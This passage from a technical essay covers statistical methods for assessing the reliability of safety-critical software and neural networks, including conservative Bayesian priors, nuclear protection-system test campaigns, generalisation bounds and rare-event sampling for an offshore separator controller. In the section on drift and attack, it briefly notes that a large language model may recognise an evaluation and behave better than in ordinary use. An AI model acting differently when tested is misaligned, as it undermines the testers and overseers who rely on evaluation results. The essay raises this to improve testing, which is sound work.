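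They compare such an assessor with one who uses a flat prior. Both want to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands. The cautious assessor adopts the flat prior's probabilities for three ranges (below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above), but makes no claim about how the probability is spread within each range.

| Failures seen | Total demands needed, flat prior | Total demands needed, conservative method |
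|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When no failures have been observed, nine tenths of the conservatism comes from making no assumption about how the prior probability is distributed within each range. The effect is large, so an assessor with real evidence about that distribution should use it.

The same paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about repairs. After a failure, a developer might fix the fault and start a new count of 4,602 demands, but it is stricter to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With the flat prior, the developer would then need at least 4,627 more demands, and up to twice that if the failure came early.

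With a strong prior, a failure adds more to the miles needed to support a claim. Suppose the claim for the car is 4.12 fatal events per billion miles. Without a fatality, the ordinary method needs about 730 million miles and the conservative method, with its 90% belief, about 190 million. According to Zhao and colleagues, one fatality raises these to 1.15 billion with a flat prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method. The second figure is so high because they allow for a good car having only one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles. Even one death would be very unlikely for a car that safe, so it is strong evidence against the assessor's original belief.

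### Doubt about whether the tests are independent

All these calculations assume independent tests. An assessor may think that hers are independent without being certain.

Salako and Zhao added this doubt to the method with one extra parameter, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If this probability equals the PFD, the tests are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. Such a system with a PFD of 1 in 10,000 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so we learn nothing about it from the tests.

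In the example, the assessor has a 5% belief that successive test results are positively correlated, and her target PFD is 1 in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, her confidence that the system meets the target first rises almost as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and falls towards zero. The fall is counterintuitive but follows from her beliefs. A system with a small non-zero PFD would eventually fail if the tests were independent, but might never fail if their results were perfectly correlated. After a very long run of successes, perfect correlation is therefore the better explanation.

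In their follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao show that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. After 100,000 failure-free tests of a system that cannot be perfect, the 99% confidence bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certain to be independent. With a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. The jump is this large partly because the required confidence is 99%. The doubt is just large enough to keep confidence in any stricter bound below 99%, and more tests of the same kind cannot remove it.

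Two things can keep confidence in the target from collapsing when test results may be correlated. The first is the possibility that the system is perfect, because a perfect system also passes any number of tests. With a 70% belief in perfection and a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence levels off at about 93% by the paper's formula. The second is a few failures. A perfectly correlated system cannot produce a mixture of successes and failures, so an early failure among successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then grow towards certainty, but this requires many more tests.

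A very long failure-free record is not bad news, but it makes it more important to check ordinary explanations for the success, such as test cases that were too easy or an oracle that missed failures. On the platform, an engineer could start the tests from widely different states of the wells and the vessel, and check the oracle by feeding it known failures. That evidence would justify a smaller initial doubt.

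### Carrying confidence to a new version

A developer who wants to keep relying on old test results after retraining has to justify doing so. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much such a justification helps. In their example, the old version of the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim that it is no worse than a human driver. The developer then releases a new version and assigns some probability to it being no worse than the old one.

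| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one requires more than a quarter of the original test miles. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the developer's 90% belief in meeting the design goal applied to the old version. For the new one, the developer has only an 80% belief that it is at least as safe as the old one. An excellent record for the old version can even count against the new one. Beyond a certain point, more miles without a fatality make it likely that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes it more probable that the new version is worse.

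Companies already make this type of argument informally. Medical device makers claim that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to an old one, and European railways have a similar rule. The calculation shows how sure they would have to be of such claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026) mention two later extensions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted the argument to vehicles that keep changing. A separate study combined the old version's record with a belief that the software may be free of faults, which helps when data on the new version are scarce.

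Confidence can also grow during the life of a single version. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a vehicle in stages. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator conservatively estimates the chance of no failure over a limited period ahead, and expands operation as the safe record gets longer. With the 90% prior belief in perfection from the earlier example, the chance of no failure over a further period one tenth as long as the failure-free record is always at least 99.6%.

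This approach is weakest at the beginning. With that prior, the total chance of a failure over all stages may still be 10%, and no schedule removes that risk. Early stages can be small so that a failure harms few people, but even a single platform has its whole crew aboard. The company would need another way to keep an early failure from becoming a rupture.

### What could justify a strong prior for a neural network

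Most of the reduction in required testing so far comes from being 90% sure of something before testing. It may be reasonable to believe that a simple shutdown program is perfect, but a neural network almost certainly makes some errors. Salako and Zhao accept that nobody can expect software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults, so they replace perfection with the goal of a system that is "safe enough".

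This weakens the basic result surprisingly little. If the assessor is 90% sure that the PFD is at most 1 in 100,000, rather than 90% sure that it is zero, the worst expected PFD after 1,000 failure-free demands rises from 3.9 to 4.9 in 100,000. But her forecasts now get worse as the period they cover gets longer, a doubt about independence can again undermine a long record, and she can never claim a PFD better than 1 in 100,000.

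The 90% is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, met their goal. Eight successes out of eight would give 90% under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods. But showing that each of the eight networks met a goal of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free demands per network. Obtaining the prior this way takes little new testing only if the earlier networks have already built up such records in service. Even then, someone has to argue that a new network, with its own data and plant, belongs to the same family.

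Failure-free simulation or a mathematical proof about part of the network's behaviour could strengthen the belief. Experts can also state a probability, but the method doesn't check it. If the stated 90% is too high, the calculated worst case is too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support priors strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars "requires investigation".

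Their main source of strong priors is the assumption that the car has a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that can stop it and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The 90% belief is then about the whole car. This is a sound way to use the method, but it doesn't establish how reliable the neural network itself is.

If the company compares the retrained network with a measured predecessor, it has to believe only that the new network is no worse, and doesn't need an absolute claim. But Zhao and colleagues stress that a general trend of improvement does not guarantee that the latest update is an improvement. They suggest large simulated test campaigns before each release, libraries of old test cases and restrictions on the training process. These measures could perhaps support 80% or 90% confidence that the new network is no worse, but the table of further miles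 shows that 99% confidence helps far more. The predecessor's record also limits the claim. If the predecessor ran for thirty years without a dangerous failure, showing that the new network is no worse supports a rate of about one dangerous failure in ten years, and not much better.

These sources are not enough for the platform's limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. Suppose the network has run for thirty years without a dangerous failure, and the company was 90% sure beforehand that it would never have one. The worst-case expected rate is then about once in 760 years. To bring it down to once in 100,000 years, the company would have had to be 99.92% sure at the start. The thirty years would then cut the worst-case chance of a dangerous failure in the next year from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 100,000, but the company would have needed evidence for the 99.92% before the network had run.

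Zhao and colleagues include an example of a modest claim, for vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas, where the requirements may be less strict. An assessor who starts with a 90% belief that the probability of failure per mile is at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 830 failure-free miles to support a claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. Testing alone would require 3,000 failure-free miles, which is still practical for an assessor who cannot justify the 90% belief.

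## Statistical tests of protection systems and trained models

Nuclear engineers have run long test campaigns of this kind on real equipment. A reactor protection system compares a few measurements with fixed limits and trips the reactor (shuts it down) when a measurement passes its limit. It acts rarely and starts from the same state each time, so it meets the conditions for failure-free testing better than most software. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, lists statistical testing among its methods for building confidence in a device, in addition to assessing how the manufacturer made it.

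### Ten thousand demands on a test reactor

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes a statistical testing campaign at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Loops of pressurized water cool the experiments inside the reactor's core. A digital system controls one of these loops and shuts down the reactor if the loop's flow, pressure or temperature indicates a fault that could speed up the chain reaction. The goal for this system was a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 10,000.

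The reactor's risk assessment listed the combinations of component failures that lead to such a demand, with a frequency for each. Chu and colleagues took the 200 most frequent combinations, which account for about 99% of all demands. A script drew 10,000 cases from these combinations in proportion to their frequency and filled in details that the risk assessment left open. For a closing valve, for example, it picked a closing time between 15 and 45 seconds. A simulation of the loop then calculated flow, pressure and temperature every tenth of a second. A test computer turned these values into electrical currents and fed them to a copy of the reactor's control system running the same software.

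The risk assessment predicts about one demand a year, so 10,000 demands correspond to roughly 10,000 years of operation. The simulations took a few days on four personal computers.

The engineers ran the same 10,000 cases twice:

| Result | First run | Second run | Second run, corrected for measurement errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip too early | 964 | 16 | 4 |
| Trip too late | 27 | 45 | 0 |
| No trip | 1 suspected | 0 | 0 |

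In the first run, the testers added artificial noise to the signals and assumed that the control system reads its inputs every 0.3 seconds, although the interval varies between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. For the second run, they removed the noise and calibrated the equipment. All the remaining late trips came from one group of temperature channels, and the early ones from one group of pressure channels. Small errors in the modules that send and read the currents explained every late trip. The engineers attributed the last four early trips to the same modules.

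The engineers therefore counted no failures. With a flat prior, the expected PFD is 1 in 10,002, which agrees with the goal, and the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000. Both figures depend on how the engineers classified the anomalies. If they had counted the 45 late trips as failures, the expected PFD would have been 46 in 10,000. They had good reason not to, because their test required a trip within half a second of detection, while the design requirements allow at least 0.78 seconds.

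The suspected failure is harder to dismiss. The engineers repeated that test case 100 times, and the system tripped every time, so they concluded that the test setup had caused the problem. But the test computer and the control system run on separate clocks, so repeating a case does not reproduce the inputs exactly. A failure that occurs in 1% of repetitions has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 of them. If the failure was real, the expected probability of failure on demand (PFD) after the first run would be 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for the Finnish nuclear regulator, had recommended deciding how to treat such cases before testing starts, because otherwise human judgement affects the result afterwards.

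The choice of test cases matters even more when repeating the exercise with a neural network. Three combinations of failures account for 86% of all demands, so most of the tests were variations on three faults. That is appropriate for estimating a PFD, because common demands should have the most weight. But the list of 200 omits about 1% of demands, and an engineer who assumed that the system would fail on all of those could claim a PFD no lower than about 1 in 100.

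Chu and colleagues considered the 200 combinations adequate for a demonstration because they cover every failure in the loop's primary circuit that the simulation represents. The device's simple logic is another reason to accept them. It trips when two of three sensors pass a fixed limit, whatever made the pressure rise, so success on common faults is good evidence that it will succeed on uncommon ones. If the device were a neural network, nobody could point to a rule like that inside it, and the omitted 1% would be a much more serious gap.

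The claim also mattered less because the reactor has a separate plant protection system as a backup. The risk assessment showed that failures of the tested system contribute little to the frequency of core damage. Chu and colleagues note that a weaker claim, which requires fewer tests, could have been enough.

### Five thousand demands at Sizewell B

According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, had to achieve a PFD of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times less strict than the goal in Idaho. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a plan to test a representative set of the equipment with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

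*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version of the system faced 5,000 simulated demands. The test was meant to support a claim that the probability of failure on demand was no more than 1 in 1,000, with the 99% confidence that Britain's nuclear regulator recommends. After n demands without a failure, the upper bound at that confidence is about 4.6/n, so the claim needs about 4,600 such demands, slightly fewer than the test used.

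To generate realistic demands on a nuclear plant's protection system, testers have to identify the events that could cause a demand, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure. They then need to know how often each event occurs and how it affects temperatures, pressures and flows. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that a plant model must produce inputs that the plant could have produced, and must produce them in the right proportions.

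The other conditions are easier to meet. Operators normally reset a protection system after each trip. Every simulated accident should end in a trip, so failures are easy to recognise.

The Sizewell system has four divisions and shuts down the reactor only when at least two of them signal a trip. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) explains that the testers had only one division available, and that the testers of the new station at Hinkley Point C face a similar constraint. The paper shows that testing one division is equivalent to testing all of them if they run identical software, because any flaw is then present in every division.

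If the four divisions ran different programs, the same number of tests would support a weaker bound. The system would fail when three divisions failed together. In the worst case, three programs would share a flaw that the fourth lacked, and tests of the fourth could not detect it. If 5,000 tests were spread evenly over the four programs, only the 3,750 tests of the other three would count, and the bound would rise from 0.92 to 1.2 in 1,000.

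This result applies to the popular idea of training several neural networks on different data and letting them vote. Suppose a company trains three networks, requires two of them to agree, and runs 30,000 failure-free tests, 10,000 on each. Only 20,000 tests count in the worst case, so the company can claim a failure probability of 1.5 in 10,000 for the group, against 1 in 10,000 if it had run all 30,000 tests on the voting group. Voting may well make the group more reliable than any single network, but the company cannot claim that benefit from failure-free tests without other evidence that the networks rarely fail together.

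Regulators sometimes ask for more than either campaign could show. Korhonen and colleagues quote a Finnish requirement that a reactor trip should fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Showing this at 95% confidence would take 300,000 failure-free tests. They thought running that many tests might be impossible in practice and proposed using a Bayesian model to add evidence about the quality of development.

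A trained network that did the same job as these protection systems could go through the same test campaigns, and 10,000 failure-free demands would support the same statistical bound. ONR guidance calls for independent checks on the final version of the software, so every retraining would require a new campaign. This may be practical for a function that acts on demand. The Idaho engineers, for example, could reuse their simulated demands and would only have to repeat the tests.

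### Adding up errors over the input space

Statistical testing of trained models is much less developed. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues reviewed the field and knew of only two recent works that explicitly used the operational profile to test machine-learning components. Both selected test cases to estimate a network's accuracy with fewer labelled examples. Other researchers consider the distribution of inputs in order to find as many failures as possible. This helps developers improve a network, but the number of failures found is not an estimate of how often the network fails in use.

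Dong and colleagues developed a method for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. On the platform, a classifier might read the sensors and decide whether a slug of liquid is arriving. The method estimates the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into cells, estimates how often an input falls into each cell and how often the classifier errs there, and adds up the products:

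probability of error = Σ (probability of cell i) × (share of errors in cell i)

Dong and colleagues use evidence about robustness to estimate the share of errors in a cell. A classifier is robust around an input if small changes to the input leave its answer the same. They estimate the proportion of nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whereas most earlier methods looked for any nearby input that changes the answer, or for the smallest change that does. They chose the proportion because every practical application accepts some level of risk. They also limit the size of the region around each example, so that all inputs inside it should have the same correct answer. One label is then enough for the whole region, and a computer can test many variations without a person judging each one.

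Dividing the inputs into cells doesn't by itself reduce the number of failure-free tests needed. The following example uses invented figures for the slug detector on two platforms.

| Situation | Share of inputs, platform A | Failure-free tests on A | Share of inputs, platform B | Tests needed for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow | 98.9% | 296,700 | 98% | 294,000 |
| Slug, all sensors sound | 1% | 3,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
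| Slug, one sensor drifting | 0.1% | 300 | 1% | 3,000 |

The 300,000 tests on platform A support an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the error probability, the same as without the division into cells. Distributing the same number of tests differently across the cells gives a weaker bound, because in the worst case all the errors are in the cell with the fewest tests relative to its share of inputs.

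The division becomes useful when the company installs the same detector on platform B, where sensors drift ten times as often during slugs. The bound rises to 1 in 10,000, because only 300 tests cover a situation that now makes up 1% of inputs. The company can restore the original bound with 2,700 more tests in that cell, without repeating the whole campaign. This assumes that the inputs within each cell have the same distribution on both platforms.

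To run fewer tests on the first platform, the assessor needs other evidence about what happens inside the cells, which robustness evidence could provide. Dong and colleagues also present their estimate as a source of the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference requires. This would address the method's main weakness for neural networks, the lack of support for a strong prior. But the estimate depends on how the cells are chosen and how accurate their probabilities are. If the assessor divides the range of each of ten sensors into ten bands, she gets 10 billion cells, and any record of operation leaves most of them empty. If she uses larger cells, she has to assume that the few points she examined in each cell represent the rest of it.

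Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles, a real ground vehicle and a healthcare application. Controlling a separator is a different kind of problem, because no input has a single right category and one slightly wrong valve position rarely matters. Whether the pressure exceeds its limit depends on a long sequence of outputs. The company would therefore need cells that describe sequences of events, and there are far more of these than cells that describe single inputs.

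### What generalisation bounds cost

Machine-learning theory offers another form of evidence. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on the examples used to measure it. The simplest version follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If an assessor tests a model on n independent examples from the operational profile, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the observed rate by ε or more is at most

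e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, she sets this equal to 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/(2ε²). For a margin of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 150 million examples. That is 5,000 times more than the 30,000 tests without failure that support an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

The two calculations differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the error rate is. It has to allow for models that are wrong about half the time, whose results vary most from one sample to the next. The failure-free calculation uses the fact that no errors occurred, which would be very unlikely if the error rate were high. Making the target margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many examples with Hoeffding's inequality, but only ten times as many failure-free tests. For rare failures, an assessor who has fresh test data should use the failure-free calculation, or its extension to a few failures.

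Both figures assume that the test examples played no part in training. Some generalisation bounds use the training data themselves, which would save the cost of separate tests. But training selects a model because it fits those data, and a model can fit them by luck. The simplest way to allow for this is to count all the models that training could have produced. A tiny network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000 forms. If it makes no errors on its training data, the number of examples needed for the same claim is

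n = (ln 2^32,000 + ln 20) / 0.0001 ≈ 220 million

With a million parameters, the figure is about 220 billion. More refined bounds can be much tighter, but the standard ones still assume that the examples are independent and come from the conditions of use. Successive readings from a plant are not independent.

Labeling adds to the cost of testing whenever a person has to decide the right answer. At ten seconds per example, 30,000 labels take about 83 hours, and 150 million take more than 200 working years. People also make mistakes. If they mislabel one example in 1,000, a flawless classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 30,000 tests, and somebody has to examine each of them. A classifier trained on people's labels may also share their mistakes, which is worse because the test then counts wrong answers as right. The company avoids most of these problems if it judges the controller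 by the pressure in the vessel, but not if it tests a component that interprets camera images or alarms.

### Estimating the operational profile

Every figure so far depends on knowing how often each situation occurs. Korhonen and colleagues point out that this limits the use of experience from other plants.

An engineer can estimate the profile from the plant's own records by placing a small hump of probability around each recorded reading and adding up the humps, a technique called kernel density estimation. This works well for common conditions. But dangerous conditions are likely to lie far from any recorded reading, where the estimate depends mostly on the shape and width the engineer chose for the humps. If an event is absent from thirty years of records, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate is still about once in ten years.

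Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by building the profile from a risk assessment, which can give a frequency for a combination of failures that has never happened. Suppose a pressure sensor on the platform drifts once in 50 years, each drift goes unnoticed for a tenth of a year, and a large slug arrives once a year. A slug would then arrive while the sensor is drifting about once in 500 years. No plant could have measured this frequency directly. But the calculation assumes that the two events are independent. If sand from the wells both disturbs the flow and damages the sensor, the combination will be more common.

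The same approach helps when few plant faults have been recorded, because testers can weight simulated faults by their calculated frequency. Testers still need realistic sensor readings for each fault. In the Idaho tests, the simulation gave the redundant sensors for each measurement the same value, although real sensors would differ slightly. This probably matters little when testing a device that compares each reading with a fixed limit. But a neural network may have learned to rely on the differences between sensors, and a test with identical readings would then miss some of its mistakes.

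A protection system has little influence on the accidents it must respond to. The platform's network controls the separator, so its valve settings affect the pressure and liquid level it will meet a minute later. Records from the old controller show the conditions that controller led to. A new network may take the separator into states that appear nowhere in those records, and each retraining can change the mix of states again. The company can take the frequency of outside disturbances from the old records, but it has to run the new network to find out which states follow.

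### Drift, attack and recognition of tests

Even a correct profile goes out of date over the years, as wells produce more water and sand and crews change how they run the plant. If new conditions arise that the tests did not cover, a cautious assessor has to add their share to the bound. Dong and colleagues recommend estimating the key quantities continuously during operation and revising the safety argument when they change.

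Monitoring works well for common conditions but is slow to detect changes in rare ones. Suppose a hazardous combination of conditions used to occur once a year on average and now occurs twice. Over five years, the company would expect ten cases instead of five. If the rate had not changed, it would have only a 3% chance of seeing ten or more, so ten cases would be fairly good evidence of a change. But even with the doubled rate, it has only a 54% chance of seeing that many within five years. The failure probability could be higher than claimed for all of that time.

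Statistical tests cannot show how likely a network is to fail under deliberate attack. If a network errs on one input in a million, it may run for a long time before it meets such an input by chance. But an attacker who can alter the sensor signals can search a copy of the network for inputs that make it fail, using efficient methods that exploit the network's own mathematics. Dong and colleagues argue that it is enough to show that bad inputs are rare, and that showing that none exist is neither necessary nor realistic. That is sensible for accidental failures, but the rarity of bad inputs offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the input. The company therefore has to keep attackers away from the signals or make sure that something else can stop the plant.

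Test results can also mislead if being tested changes how the system behaves. A large language model, for example, may recognise an evaluation and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Similarly, simulated pressure-sensor signals may arrive at perfectly regular intervals and without noise, and a neural network trained partly on such signals may have learned to treat them differently from real ones. The Idaho engineers removed artificial noise from their signals to make the results easier to interpret, which was reasonable for a device with fixed limits but would be risky for a neural network. Testers can check for the problem by training a separate classifier to tell test signals from recordings of the plant. If it succeeds, the network could be picking up the same differences, and the testers should make the signals more realistic before they count any passes.

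## Simulation, rare-event sampling and extrapolation

The company can connect its actual network to a simulated separator and count how often the simulated vessel ruptures. If each run covers one year and the yearly probability of a rupture is p, the relative error of an estimate from n independent runs is

√((1 − p) / (n p)) ≈ 1 / √(n p)

The expected number of ruptures in n runs is np, and estimating p with an error of 10% takes about 100 ruptures. At p = 1 in 100,000, that requires ten million runs, and *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. The thousand fast computers that could simulate 300,000 plant-years in 110 days would need ten years to complete them.

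If no run produced a rupture, 300,000 runs would be enough. But if the network's rupture rate is close to the limit, the company will probably see a few ruptures, too few to tell whether the true rate is half or twice the limit. Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more frequent in the simulation and correcting the estimate for this.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are. She draws the conditions x of each run from a steered distribution q instead of the operational profile r, and gives each run a weight:

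w(x) = r(x) / q(x)

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ)

F is 1 if the run ends in a rupture and 0 otherwise. If the steering makes a condition 250 times as common, each rupture caused by that condition counts as 1/250 of a rupture. On average, the estimate equals the true probability, as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every condition that can cause a rupture.

Suppose the vessel ruptures only when a large slug coincides with a drifting sensor, which happens in 1 year in 500, and the network mishandles 1 such case in 200. Then p is 1 in 100,000. The engineer steers half of her 40,000 runs into this combination, and about 100 of them end in a rupture. Each rupture has a weight of 0.004 (1/500 divided by 1/2), so the estimate is 100 × 0.004 / 40,000, or 1 in 100,000. The error is about 10%, and plain simulation would need 250 times as many runs to match it.

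Suppose the network has a second weakness, which causes a rupture in 1 ordinary year in 100,000 and brings the true probability to 2 in 100,000. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 ordinary runs reveals this weakness, in which case the engineer reports half the true probability, still with a calculated error of 10%. If one ordinary run does end in a rupture, its weight is about 2 and the estimate rises to 6 in 100,000. The estimates are right on average over many campaigns, but the company runs only one. The engineer calculates the error from the same runs as the estimate, so it is too small whenever those runs have missed a weakness.

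A bound that allows for this is available from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a collaboration between the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV. They draw a share α of the runs from the steered distribution and the rest from the ordinary one, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true probability is then at most

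estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. They tried the bound on a simulated drone that had to stay within height limits and broke them in about 1.37% of runs. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% for plain simulation.

Failures that common are a much easier case than the platform's. For the 40,000 runs in the example, the last term of the bound alone is 43 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, over forty times the estimate. Lowering the bound to 2 in 100,000 would take about 1.8 million runs, compared with about 600,000 for plain simulation with the usual binomial bound.

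A better formula could recover only part of this loss. By the 3/n rule, 20,000 ordinary runs without a rupture show only that ruptures occur in fewer than about 15 of every 100,000 ordinary runs. The engineer can use fewer runs only if she has another reason to believe that ordinary conditions are safe.

Ray and Thakkar get that reason from a proof. In one of their examples, an automated solver proves that a small monitoring program behaves correctly on 99.43% of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Each test on the remaining inputs is then 176 times as informative as a test on the whole range. If a similar proof ruled out ruptures everywhere except in the combination of slug and drift, 600 failure-free runs with that combination would support a figure of 1 in 100,000 for the platform. But Ray and Thakkar worked with conventional programs, and it is much harder to prove anything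 about a neural network.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and on the platform the highest pressure in the run is an obvious choice. The engineer sets rising pressure thresholds, with rupture as the last, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each one:

P(rupture) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F₄ | F₃) × P(F₅ | F₄)

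Here F₁ is the event that the pressure passes the first threshold, and so on.

She starts with 1,000 ordinary runs and sets the first threshold at the pressure that the top 100 exceeded. She then makes small random changes to the conditions of those 100 runs, keeps a change only if the pressure still exceeds the threshold, and continues until she has 1,000 runs above it. She uses the top 100 of these to set the second threshold in the same way. If a tenth of the runs exceed the threshold at each of five levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, from about 5,000 runs.

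The error is larger than the 10% that ten million plain runs would give. If the runs at each level were independent, each level would contribute a squared relative error of 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, and the five together would give √0.045, or 21%. Reducing the error to 10% would then take about 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in all. But runs after the first level are not independent, because each is a small variation on another. If the 1,000 runs at each later level are equivalent to only 300 independent ones, the error is 36%.

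The loss of accuracy from using dependent runs can be much greater. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, used subset simulation as a baseline on a mathematical test function with 100 to 300 inputs and a failure probability of about 3.5 in 10 million. With 50,000 runs per level, independent runs would have given an error of about 3%, but the estimates varied by 23% to 25% between repetitions. About a fiftieth as many independent runs would have given the same accuracy.

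A poorly chosen score can also hide a type of failure. Suppose in 1 year in 10,000 a sensor freezes, the network closes the gas outlet and the vessel ruptures without warning. The first 1,000 runs have a 90% chance of containing no such year. The engineer would continue from the 100 runs with the highest pressures, all caused by slugs, and small changes to these may never produce a frozen sensor. If they don't, she would report 1 in 100,000 when the true figure is 11 in 100,000.

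Some systems have no obvious score. For these, Wang and colleagues use a learned score, which measures how close an input's representation inside a neural network lies to those of known failures. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, whose average probability of error under small disturbances of the image was 4.03 in 1,000. Five versions of their method gave average estimates between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while conventional subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000. However, an error rate of 4 in 1,000 is not rare, and the method needs examples of failure to learn from. A company that has never seen its network cause a rupture would first have to produce such examples in simulation.

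### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Searching for a failure is easier than estimating how often failures occur. A search can stop at the first failure, regardless of how likely the conditions were, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference clearly because it measured both tasks on the same systems, although those systems are now old.

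The DeepMind researchers used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. Neural networks trained by trial and error controlled both. The fully trained networks failed too rarely to show a pattern, so the researchers trained another network to predict failures, using records of earlier versions that failed more often. They searched for failures by drawing many starting conditions and running the one with the highest predicted risk. They also used the predictions for importance sampling, to estimate how often the fully trained networks failed.

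| Task | Plain runs | Guided runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the frequency, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the frequency, body | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five trained networks. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true frequency 95% of the time, which is a much looser requirement than a 10% error. Including the computing time used to train the predictor reduced the savings in the search for failures to 27-fold for the car and 61-fold for the body.

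Plain testing was a poor way to choose between versions of the body's controller. After 500,000 runs, 36 of the 50 versions had not failed once, so plain testing could not rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimate led to a version more than three times as reliable. This may be the most useful result for a company that retrains its network and wants to know whether the new version is worse.

The approach assumes that the final network fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the situations in which one of the body's controllers had failed during training, it handled all of them but still fell in others. Zhao and colleagues' suggested libraries of old test cases have the same weakness. Uesato and colleagues also warn that if the predictor underestimates the danger of some conditions, a limited number of runs will often give too low an estimate.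 They suggest running plain simulation alongside and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation, but it helps only when the missed failures are common enough for plain simulation to find.

### When the sampler misses part of the failures

Recent methods use neural networks to learn where to sample. Helal and Elvira use a normalising flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. The transformation is reversible, so the engineer can calculate the exact density at every sampled point, and therefore its weight.

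In one test with two inputs and a failure probability of 2.51 in 10 million, Helal and Elvira's method gave an average of 2.48 in 10 million, with a spread of 7.6% between repetitions. Each repetition needed 72,000 evaluations, whereas plain simulation would need nearly 700 million for the same spread. In a test with 40 inputs and a failure probability of 4.6 in a million, the spread was 12%. The test problems are formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly, so Helal and Elvira could check the answers against ten billion direct evaluations. A company that needs rare-event sampling because its simulator is slow could not check its answers this way.

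Helal and Elvira's results also show that the error can be large when the sampler covers only some of the failures. One test function had four separate failure regions and a total probability of about 1 in 100,000. With a two-component sampler, the error was 51% at 50 evaluations per training step and still 38% at 1,000. Because the problem is symmetrical, a sampler that found only two of the four regions would have an error of about 50%. With four components, the error fell to between 1% and 3%. Helal and Elvira say that choosing the number of components is easy when the engineer knows the number of failure modes. An engineer testing a neural network usually doesn't know that number.

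Repeating an estimate does not necessarily reveal that it is too low. On a harder function with 51 inputs, the true failure probability was 13.7 in a million. REIN, an earlier method based on normalising flows, gave an average of 3.0 in a million over 100 repetitions, less than a quarter of the true value.

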